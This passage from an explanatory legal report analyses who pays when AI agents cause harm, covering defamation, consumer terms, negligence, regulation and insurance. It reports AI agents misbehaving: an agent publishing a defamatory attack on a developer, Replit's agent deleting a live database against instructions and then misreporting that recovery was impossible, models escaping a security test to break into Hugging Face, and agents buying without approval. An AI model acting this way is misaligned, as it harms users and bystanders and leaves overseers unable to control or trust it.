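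Section 7.08 covers wrongs that an agent commits with apparent authority while dealing or communicating with others, and the Restatement's comments give defamation as an example. It applies even if the agent isn't an employee. The roofing company's customers saw the post on the company's own page and had good reason to think the company was speaking. The Rathbun post named no person or firm behind it, so the section would be little help to Shambaugh. Like section 7.07, section 7.08 requires that the agent itself commit a wrong.

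Two Yale law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposed a way around that obstacle in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that people could escape liability under rules based on intention by using software that has no intentions. They would judge what the software does by an objective standard and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. A company should not owe less care because it replaced an employee with a program. In the roofer's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable person writing for the company would have posted the conviction without checking court records. A reasonable person clearly would not have, so sections 7.07 and 7.08 could apply.

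The proposal would help public figures less. Actual malice is a constitutional rule about what a publisher knew or doubted, and state judges can't replace it with a reasonableness test. Someone like Starbuck would need the Supreme Court to accept the change.

An objective standard also does not settle how the user and the companies behind the software should share the damages. *Acting with AI*, the framework that would limit a user's liability for an unwanted Davos sponsorship, uses the agent's log to divide them and takes the Shambaugh incident as one of its cases. It would have a court look at each stage separately. In its analysis, asking an agent to fix bugs and write a blog was lawful, but the attack departed from that task, and publishing it was a high-risk step that should have required confirmation.

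Under this framework, the operator's share of liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or the company that deployed the software could bear the main liability if it let agents publish damaging claims without review. A user who turns on an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning takes on more of the blame, but that would not excuse a design that lets an agent invent accusations. If the agent's log is missing or incomplete, the court can hold this against whoever was responsible for it.

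The log is a sensible place to start, but the framework is too lenient toward some users. It treats a user who sets only a goal like a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. A victim can sue a human contractor, but software has no money, so the framework has to move the liability to the developer. That works for a commercial service that posts without asking by default, but it works badly for OpenClaw, which is free. The operator configured OpenClaw, supplied it with models from several companies and told it not to ask before posting. The operator was also in the best position to prevent the attack, and could have done so by reading the posts. Whether a developer is also liable for a defective product is a separate question.

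### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has protected websites from most defamation suits over what their users post. Under it, no "provider or user" of an online service counts as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the information.

GitHub and Facebook would probably be safe from suits over posts by agents they merely host. Companies whose models write the posts are in a weaker position. Bloomberg Government notes that section 230 may not apply if a court regards the AI as the company's own product. None of the arguments that Haynes Boone lists from OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Walters case relied on section 230.

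Because section 230 also protects users, the roofing company might argue that the model's provider wrote the post and the company had only passed it on. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), the appeals court allowed this kind of defense to a man who had published someone else's email. But the email's writer had not been asked to write it, whereas the agent wrote the post for the roofing company and on its instructions. That makes the company at least partly responsible for creating the post. And if the software is only the company's instrument, nobody else provided the words.

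### An operator nobody can name

Shambaugh never learned publicly who ran the agent. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

An American claimant in Shambaugh's position can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena, an order requiring GitHub to hand over the account's email and internet addresses. Because courts protect anonymous speech, many follow Dendrite v. Doe (2001) or Doe v. Cahill (2005), which require the claimant to try to notify the anonymous person and show evidence for the claim before learning the name. Shambaugh would need to show evidence early on that the post made false statements of fact, which is the weakest part of his case.

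The subpoena might also fail to identify the operator. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine, and the operator switched between models so that no single company saw everything it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists neither the operator's name nor the underlying model. A company that had billed the operator for a model or a server could probably supply a name, but the claimant would first have to find out which company. The claimant would have to pay for all this before knowing whether the operator could pay damages, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

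Shambaugh wants rules that require AI to identify itself, make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Platforms would have a duty to enforce them. Such rules would mostly catch careless operators, because a determined harasser would register under a false name. Platforms could make that harder by checking identities.

### Retractions, takedowns and injunctions

The roofer's cheapest step is to write to the rival company and ask for a correction. In some states a claimant can't recover punitive damages without doing so, as Walters found. If the company ignores the letter, it can no longer say it didn't know. That could be costly for a firm whose agent also answers its mail, since a court is unlikely to accept that nobody had read the complaint.

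A correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation. *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary from the German research institute HIIG, describes how search engines indexed the Rathbun post and journalists repeated its contents, so the claims would survive its deletion. The roofer should ask for the correction to appear on the same account, and should send it to any site that repeated the accusation.

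If the company refuses, the roofer can ask for an injunction. Some American courts will order a defendant not to repeat a statement after a trial has found it defamatory, as the California Supreme Court allowed in Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen (2007). The order has to be narrow, which makes it difficult to obey when an agent writes the posts. An agent told not to repeat that the roofer "was convicted of fraud" may write the next week that he "has a criminal past". The company could comply by blocking every mention of his name or by having a person review the posts.

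Winning against the author doesn't guarantee that the post comes down, either. In Hassell v. Bird (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against a former client over Yelp reviews, and the trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court held that section 230 protected Yelp from the order. If the roofer's rival had gone out of business, or the author were as anonymous as Rathbun's operator, the page could stay up unless the host chose to delete it.

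European hosts have less protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site can become liable if it leaves illegal content online after receiving a proper notice. In England, a court that has ruled for the claimant can order the website to remove the statement. Claimants don't have to prove fault under English or German law to have a false accusation taken down, so a roofer in Munich or Manchester could get the post removed without showing what anyone at the rival company knew.

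## Can the company that provides the agent be made to pay?

A user who seeks compensation from the provider must first deal with the contract that the provider wrote. Shops and bystanders never agreed to that contract, so its limits don't bind them, but they also can't sue to enforce its promises.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what Dots do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also supervise the agent, watch their accounts and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clause to September 30, 2026. A user whose agent buys the wrong boots has therefore agreed to take the complaint to a bank that may not owe a refund.

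OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude indirect losses and cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and a new subscriber at most $100. If a hijacked agent sent $900 to a fake shop, neither could recover the full loss from OpenAI.

Google (2026) caps its liability to American users at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's guide to its browser agent, holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases, and warns that the agent might end up "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission". Google's separate checkout feature doesn't buy if the price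 has risen above the total the user confirmed, but Google refers customers who receive the wrong item to the shop.

Perplexity's terms cap its liability at a lower amount, which an automated summary, ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Terms of Service*, gives as $100 or six months' payments. Perplexity has separate terms for Comet.

| Provider | Cap on liability | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' payments | Arbitration or small-claims court, with no class actions |
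| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Perplexity | $100 or six months' payments | Arbitration, with no class actions |

Arbitration is a private hearing whose result is usually final. Before arbitration, OpenAI's users must spend up to 60 days trying to settle. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and Perplexity's *Terms of Service* (2026) also let users opt out. Few people will think to do so in their first month with a new app.

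Shops and platforms have written similar clauses. According to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026), Target treats every order from its assistant as authorized by the customer. Because the assistant is the seller's software, section 10(2) of UETA may still let customers cancel orders that resulted from their own mistakes while using it.

Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and made users solely responsible for what their agents do there (*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). The clause may determine who bears liability between Meta and its users, but it doesn't stop someone defamed by an agent on Moltbook from suing either of them.

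### When can a court refuse to enforce the terms?

American judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. California law governs OpenAI's and Google's terms, and it requires the user to show unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it contains. Courts weigh the two on a sliding scale, so a user challenging a very harsh term needs less proof that the process was unfair.

An unconscionable process is the easier half to prove, because customers don't negotiate the terms of a $20 OpenAI subscription. But the chance to opt out of arbitration weakens the argument. In Mohamed v. Uber (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the process was not unconscionable for drivers who had 30 days to opt out, even though opting out was inconvenient.

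The ban on class actions matters most for small losses, and it is also the hardest term to attack. California's courts used to strike down such bans when a company took small sums from many customers. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax that AT&T had charged them on a phone it advertised as free, about a dollar less than Geoffrey Fowler lost on his eggs. The US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule.

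Users are more likely to succeed when they challenge unusual arbitration procedures. In Heckman v. Live Nation (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules for mass arbitration, partly because the results of a few cases could bind customers who had no say in them. OpenAI's system groups similar claims into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator per batch. It looks fairer because each batch gets its own hearing, but a court could still object to the details.

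Courts may refuse to enforce a cap on damages when the harm is serious or deliberate. In Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions (2010), a California court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that limited a family's recovery to the price of the Kilimanjaro trip on which their relative died. The state's civil code also bars a company from using a contract to excuse its own fraud or willful injury. The California Supreme Court applied that rule to caps in New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025), but said that companies may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

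A court will probably enforce a cap on the provider's liability if the agent simply places a wrong order. It is less likely to do so if the provider knew that its agent was buying things without asking and hid this from users.

### Did the provider break a promise?

A user can bring a contract claim only if the provider broke a promise. When OpenAI announced Operator, it said the agent should ask before submitting an order, which is close to a promise. But OpenAI now supplies its services "as is", with no warranty that they will be free of errors, and its terms exclude earlier agreements. Google words its promises cautiously. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says the agent is "designed to ask" for confirmation before purchases and that Google's safeguards don't guarantee protection.

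A specific statement inside the product would be stronger evidence. If the screen where a user connects a card reads "We will always ask before you pay", a judge may well treat those words as part of the contract. The provider could then dispute the amount, arguing that the price of the eggs is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude, and that the user lost only the value of a confirmation. The user could answer that the unwanted charge resulted directly from the missing confirmation.

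Someone in Fowler's position could take that argument to a small-claims court, which OpenAI's terms allow. In California, filing a claim of up to $1,500 costs $30, and a winner can usually recover the fee. That is a lot of trouble to recover $31.43, but reasonable for a $200 order.

Stern and Greenwood make the more ambitious suggestion that the company providing the software could be the user's legal agent. Because a company is a legal person, this would avoid the objection that software can't be an agent. If the company bought something against the user's instructions, it would owe the user for the loss, as a human assistant would.

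Providers can't defeat this argument just by denying in their terms that they are agents, since under the Restatement a label doesn't determine whether someone is an agent. It is harder to show that the provider agreed to act for the user and under the user's control, because a user instructs the software and not OpenAI's staff. The Ninth Circuit's view of Comet as a tool that the customer operates also favors the provider, at least for agents that run on the customer's own computer.

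Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that current agency law can't deal properly with the developer's role. The user appears to be the only principal, yet the developer has a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what the agent does. She would adapt agency law instead of abandoning it.

Her description fits a shopping agent well. The user asks for running shoes, but the provider has already decided how often the agent asks for approval and perhaps which shops pay a fee when the agent buys from them. It is odd to hold the user responsible for such choices, which the user can't see.

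### What Replit did for a customer

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an app. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

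The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

This is a good outcome by the standards of the field, and it was reached without a court, but it was good mostly because of the backup. The Register reported that Lemkin ran up more than $600 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan within a few days. A refund of that sum would have been poor compensation for a business that had lost its only customer list. Lemkin also described the deletion to a large online audience as it happened, and a customer without one might have waited longer for an answer.

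### Negligence and the economic loss rule

If the rollback had failed and Lemkin had sued Replit for negligence, he would have had to show that Replit owed him a duty of care and that its breach of that duty harmed him. Connecting an experimental agent to a live database without a safeguard looks careless enough to be a breach. The obstacle is the economic loss rule, which usually prevents people from recovering lost money in negligence when they have suffered no injury or property damage.

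Courts have two main reasons for the rule. First, judges don't want tort law to rewrite the parties' contract. In Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change his loan, because the claim grew out of the loan contract. Second, when the parties have no contract, judges worry that liability would have no limit. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the same court held that local businesses couldn't recover the income they lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away.

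The second reason is a serious problem for shops. If an agent orders 100 mugs and the shop has to take them back, the shop loses money on postage and packing. It has no contract with the provider and its property isn't damaged, so it probably has no negligence claim.

The rule doesn't bar defamation claims, and in Rattagan v. Uber (2024) the California Supreme Court allowed some claims that a company had fraudulently concealed facts from a business partner. A provider that hid evidence of unapproved purchases could face a similar claim. Lost data is a borderline case, since courts disagree about whether it counts as damaged property.

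Physical harm removes the obstacle. When Muse gave Matt Robb's home address to a buyer, the result was a bad rating. If the buyer had attacked him, Robb could have sued Meta for negligence, and they would have argued about whether Meta should have foreseen the danger and what Robb had approved.

### Is an AI agent a product?

A person injured by a defective product can sue its maker without a contract. Gabison and Xian list the three kinds of defect American law recognizes: faults in design, manufacturing and warnings. They describe product liability as strict, meaning the maker is liable for a defect even if it was careful, although in practice many states ask whether a design or warning was reasonable. A person harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless.

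Subscription software has features of both a product and a service, and courts haven't settled which rules apply. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed over flaws in the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The lack of a confirmation step in an agent is also a design flaw.

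That would help a user whose agent ordered a meal with peanuts for a child after the user had mentioned the child's allergy. It wouldn't help the buyer of the wrong boots, because the economic loss rule applies to product claims as well. The leading case is Seely v. White Motor (1965), in which a truck bounced so badly that its owner couldn't use it for work. The California Supreme Court held that strict liability didn't cover his lost profits, but he recovered them because the maker had promised in writing that the truck had no defects. Providers' terms contain so few promises because providers have learned from cases like this.

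### Unfair and deceptive practices

Consumer protection laws avoid much of this difficulty because they are meant for people who lost money. Every state bans deceptive business practices in some form, and most let consumers sue. Some set minimum damages or make the company pay a winning consumer's legal fees, which makes a small case easier to bring. A provider would be an obvious defendant if it advertised that its agent always asks before buying, while knowing that it sometimes didn't. An arbitration clause can still keep the claim out of court.

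The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) isn't bound by that clause, and it has dealt with charges that customers never approved. Around 2011, children began spending money in games on their parents' phones and tablets. Apple asked for a password but didn't tell parents that entering it allowed unlimited purchases for 15 minutes. Google and Amazon at first asked for no password, and Google later added one that allowed purchases for 30 minutes.

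| Company | How the case ended | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Settlement, January 2014 | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | Settlement, September 2014 | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | Ruling against the company in 2016, end of the appeals in 2017 | More than $70 million in charges eligible |

The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Amazon pointed out that it refunded parents who asked. The judge replied that the time parents spent chasing refunds was itself a harm.

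A user who connects a card to an agent hasn't approved every later order, just as a parent who typed a password once had not approved everything a child bought in the next 15 minutes. Providers would answer that their users have read warnings, but Google's warning about purchases made without permission is on a help page, and the FTC's orders required express, informed consent before a charge.

Refunds are now harder for the FTC to obtain. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that the power the FTC had used to sue Amazon in federal court doesn't cover refunds. The FTC can still obtain them by settlement, after a slower internal proceeding, or when a company breaks a specific rule, but no such rule deals with AI agents.

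The FTC has started to look at the companies that make AI agents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report mentions unwanted purchases, so there is little reason to expect the investigation to lead to refunds for users.

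### Three American reforms

California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but a provider can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the user shares the fault. OpenAI's terms require users to supervise their Dots, which will help the company make that last argument.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would change far more. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would not apply to claims under the bill. Individuals, groups of consumers and state attorneys general could sue developers in federal court and recover lawyers' fees. Terms that waive a right or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would put the caps and class-action bans at risk.

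Under the bill, a court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would help users who can't inspect the software. In a design claim, users would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and they could easily point to a confirmation screen. Failure to warn would be a weaker claim, because the duty to warn doesn't cover risks that are "open and obvious" to an ordinary user, and providers would say that everybody knows agents make mistakes. Strict liability would also require the product to be "unreasonably dangerous", a term that fits poorly when the agent's mistake was buying overpriced eggs.

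Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, directly addresses shopping agents. The June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user could see on request. No contract could waive these duties. Affiliate links might still be allowed as long as the agent doesn't put them ahead of the consumer's interests, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*.

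These are much the same duties that a human agent owes, and a user whose agent broke them would expect compensation. The bill as introduced on July 21 doesn't provide it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open when an agent can bind its user, and how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected.

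The draft has other gaps. It would let users complain to the FTC but give them no right to sue. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to control its agents, but only a pattern of violations would count against it, so a single bad order probably wouldn't. A working group would study fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes involving agents, but its stated task would be to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of consumers.

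Still, the draft would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, which would reopen the route to refunds that the Supreme Court narrowed. Much would then depend on the FTC, and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, worries about its independence now that the Supreme Court has let the president fire its commissioners. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something. Without such records, an agent's mistake about what the user wanted may look much like favoritism toward the provider.

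Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, which American courts are still debating. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

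OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area on December 2, a week too early for the new rules to cover it. A later software update may change that, since an update that substantially changes a product can make it count as a new one. OpenClaw, the free software behind the post about Scott Shambaugh, is probably exempt, because the directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

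The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work. If an agent deleted a family's photo archive, the family could claim, but Lemkin could not because his database was for business. The directive leaves out pure financial loss, so it gives nothing to the buyer of the wrong boots or to a roofer with a damaged reputation.

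Fault-based claims under national law remain possible. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make them easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. Consumers also have rights against the supplier of a faulty digital service under a 2019 directive. If an agent lacks a confirmation step that its supplier advertised, the user can demand a fix and, if none comes, get a lower price or end the contract. Whether the supplier must also pay for the boots depends on each country's law of damages.

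The Digital Fairness Act, the Commission's planned update of consumer law, may not fill the gap. The Commission's 2025 consultation concentrated on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalization, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It did not focus on who pays when an agent simply makes a mistake, though rules on manipulative design could apply to a provider whose agent steers users toward shops that pay the provider. The Commission had scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

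## When can insurance cover the loss?

Providers' terms often limit a user's claim to a few hundred dollars, and a shop or bystander who wins in court may be unable to collect if the defendant has no money. Insurance can supply the money, because an insurer agrees in advance to pay for certain losses in return for a premium.

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss. Third-party cover, or liability insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to someone else, and usually the cost of defending the claim. When the gym chain's purchasing agent wrongly cancelled 200 exercise mats, the chain owed the manufacturer $1,600, which is a liability. If the agent had ordered 200 too many mats, the chain would have lost its own money, and a liability policy would not have covered the loss.

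Victims depend on the defendant's liability insurance. A roofer whom a rival's AI agent accused of fraud doesn't need his own policy if the rival's covers defamation. But he normally can't collect from the rival's insurer until he wins or settles his case.

### Does an ordinary business policy respond?

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have still paid for AI-related losses because the policies didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI".

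Whether a policy covers a loss depends mostly on the type of harm. The standard American policy for businesses is commercial general liability (CGL). Its Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage, and its Coverage B applies to "personal and advertising injury", which traditionally includes defamation, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. A CGL policy therefore fits the roofer's claim but not Jake Moffatt's, because Air Canada's chatbot caused Moffatt only a financial loss. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is the usual cover for customers' financial losses from a firm's mistakes.

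| What the agent did | Policy most likely to respond | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Posted that a roofer was convicted of fraud | CGL, Coverage B | The policy may contain an AI exclusion |
| Promised a customer a discount that didn't exist | E&O | The policy may cover only professional services |
| Deleted a client's database | Technology E&O or cyber | Each insurer may point to the other policy |
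| Sent the firm's money to a fake shop | Crime or cyber | The limit may be low, and many firms have no crime policy |
| Ordered 200 mats too many | Usually none | Insurers treat bad purchases as a normal business cost |

The wording of a complaint can also decide whether the insurer pays. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "classification risk", since the same mistake may fall under different policies depending on whether the claimant alleges a software defect or a privacy breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that cyber insurers now often cover AI explicitly, but with limits far below the policy's overall limit.

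Some policies also use definitions that assume a human. If a policy defines "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an agent does by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define "user", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

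Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents. The report estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude the risk. AIUC would benefit if businesses bought explicit cover instead, but it is uncertain whether silent policies would cover a loss. In February 2026, as CSIS notes, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

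### The new AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American commercial general liability (CGL) insurers build on. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to cover for injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

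ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. An AI agent that writes posts and messages clearly fits this definition. If the rival roofing company's policy contains exclusion CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, its insurer could refuse to pay for the false post, and the rival might not be able to pay the roofer either.

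W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Berkley wrote it for E&O policies and policies that protect directors and officers. CSIS objects that a defendant could lose cover merely because the complaint mentions AI. Lathrop GPM notes that such exclusions can apply to chatbot statements, so a company in Air Canada's position could lose the cover that suits its mistake.

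Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Insurers file state by state, so one company can account for dozens of records. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the insurers that filed.

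It is less clear how many customers have lost cover. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that an insurer may file an exclusion to keep the option open and then add it only to risky accounts. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article pointed out that no leading court case yet shows how judges will read such exclusions.

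Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting more exclusions, specifically for AI agents. British insurers seem more willing to cover AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some now do so expressly, and *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) describes one insurer adding AI cover to a policy for intellectual property disputes.

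### What a business can buy

AIUC sells liability insurance to companies that supply AI agents and to their customers. A company must first be certified under AIUC-1, the startup's own standard, and outside assessors test its agent every quarter. The standard has more than 50 controls, including ones for hidden instructions and unauthorized actions, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that safer agents get better terms. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

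Armilla sells policies for a group of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists cover for third parties' financial losses from AI errors, defamation, leaked data and agents' wrong decisions. The underwriters review each system before setting a price. In one of the document's examples, which resembles the Air Canada case, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers bring a class action, and the insurance pays the settlement above a deductible. A single claim like Moffatt's would probably fall below the deductible.

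Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a product called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than that. This avoids arguments about fault, but it can leave a rare, expensive mistake uncovered. If the gym chain's agent handled 2,000 orders a year and got one wrong, its error rate would be 0.05%, and the policy would probably pay nothing even if that order cost the chain a lot of money.

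| Product | What triggers payment | Limit | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | A claim over a failure by the insured agent | Up to $50 million per insured | AIUC-1 certificate, with tests every quarter |
| Armilla | A third party's claim over an AI error, output or action | Up to $25 million per insured and $5 million per model | Technical review of each system |
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below the agreed target | Agreed with the customer | Munich Re evaluates the system first |

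No paid claim under any of these policies seems to be public. Armilla labels its examples as illustrations. Buyers therefore can't yet tell how the insurers will treat a disputed claim, such as one where the agent followed a badly worded instruction.

All three sell to businesses, and consumers have almost nothing comparable. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 2026) describes a British household policy for humanoid robots, which is the closest product by name, but it doesn't insure software that shops. A home policy with a cyber add-on may cover online fraud, which could help a user whose hijacked agent paid $900 to a fake shop but would not help one whose agent bought the wrong boots. American Express's promise to protect cardholders from agents' errors is closer to what the second user needs, although it comes with the card rather than as an insurance policy.

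Home insurance may come to cover less for people who use agents. Big “I” reports that in some states homeowners' policies now exclude personal injury claims over AI-generated content. Under such a policy, a person whose agent defames a neighbor could have to pay for a lawyer as well as any damages.

### Pricing a refund agent

Suppose an online retailer's agent decides 200,000 refund requests a year. It gets 0.05% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $120.

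200,000 × 0.0005 = 100 mistakes

100 × $120 = $12,000 in expected losses

The premium also has to pay for staff, brokers, taxes and profit. If the insurer plans to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, a share known as the loss ratio, it charges:

$12,000 ÷ 0.60 = $20,000

That is 10 cents per decision. The premium depends heavily on the error rate (at 0.5% it would be $200,000), so insurers want to test an agent before they quote a price.

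The policy would need both types of cover, since an unjustified refund is the retailer's own loss, while a wrongly refused one leads to a customer's claim. But a sensible retailer might not buy it, because a loss of about $12,000 a year is small and predictable, and the retailer saves $8,000 by paying for the mistakes itself. Insurance is worth more against rare, large losses, but those are much harder to price.

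### When one update hits everyone

An insurer with 50 such retailers would collect $1 million in premiums and expect to pay $600,000 in claims. If the mistakes are independent, chance variation largely cancels out, and total claims will be within $17,000 of $600,000 in about 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose all 50 agents run on the same model, and its supplier releases a faulty update that makes them get 20% of refunds wrong for one day. Each retailer handles about 548 requests a day, so it makes about 110 mistakes that cost $13,150, more than it would normally lose in a year. Together, the 50 retailers lose about $657,500.

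| What happens during the year | Claims from 50 retailers | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary mistakes | $600,000 | $1 million |
| Ten retailers have a one-day fault, each on a different day | About $730,000 | $1 million |
| All 50 have a one-day fault on the same day | About $1.26 million | $1 million |
| All 50 have the fault for a week | About $5.2 million | $1 million |

Raising the premium only partly solves this. If each retailer could expect a one-day fault every five years, the insurer would add $2,630 to the expected loss and charge about $24,400. If the faults were separate, around ten retailers would claim each year, and the insurer could easily pay them. If the retailers shared a model, the insurer might have no claims for four years and 50 in the fifth. That year's $1.22 million in premiums wouldn't cover the claims, so the insurer would need reserves and would charge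 customers for holding them. Nobody has enough history to know whether a fault like this happens every five years or every fifty.

CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The size of a single loss is also hard to predict. CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

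Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They are probably right about refund errors, because a large insurer could survive even the $5.2 million week. An insurer could also cap what it pays for faults in any one model, or require customers to test an update on a few requests first. The worry is more serious for agents that move large sums or control important systems.

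### Compulsory insurance, bonds and funds

Voluntary insurance leaves victims unprotected when the person responsible didn't buy it and can't pay damages. Legislatures addressed a similar problem with cars. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power.

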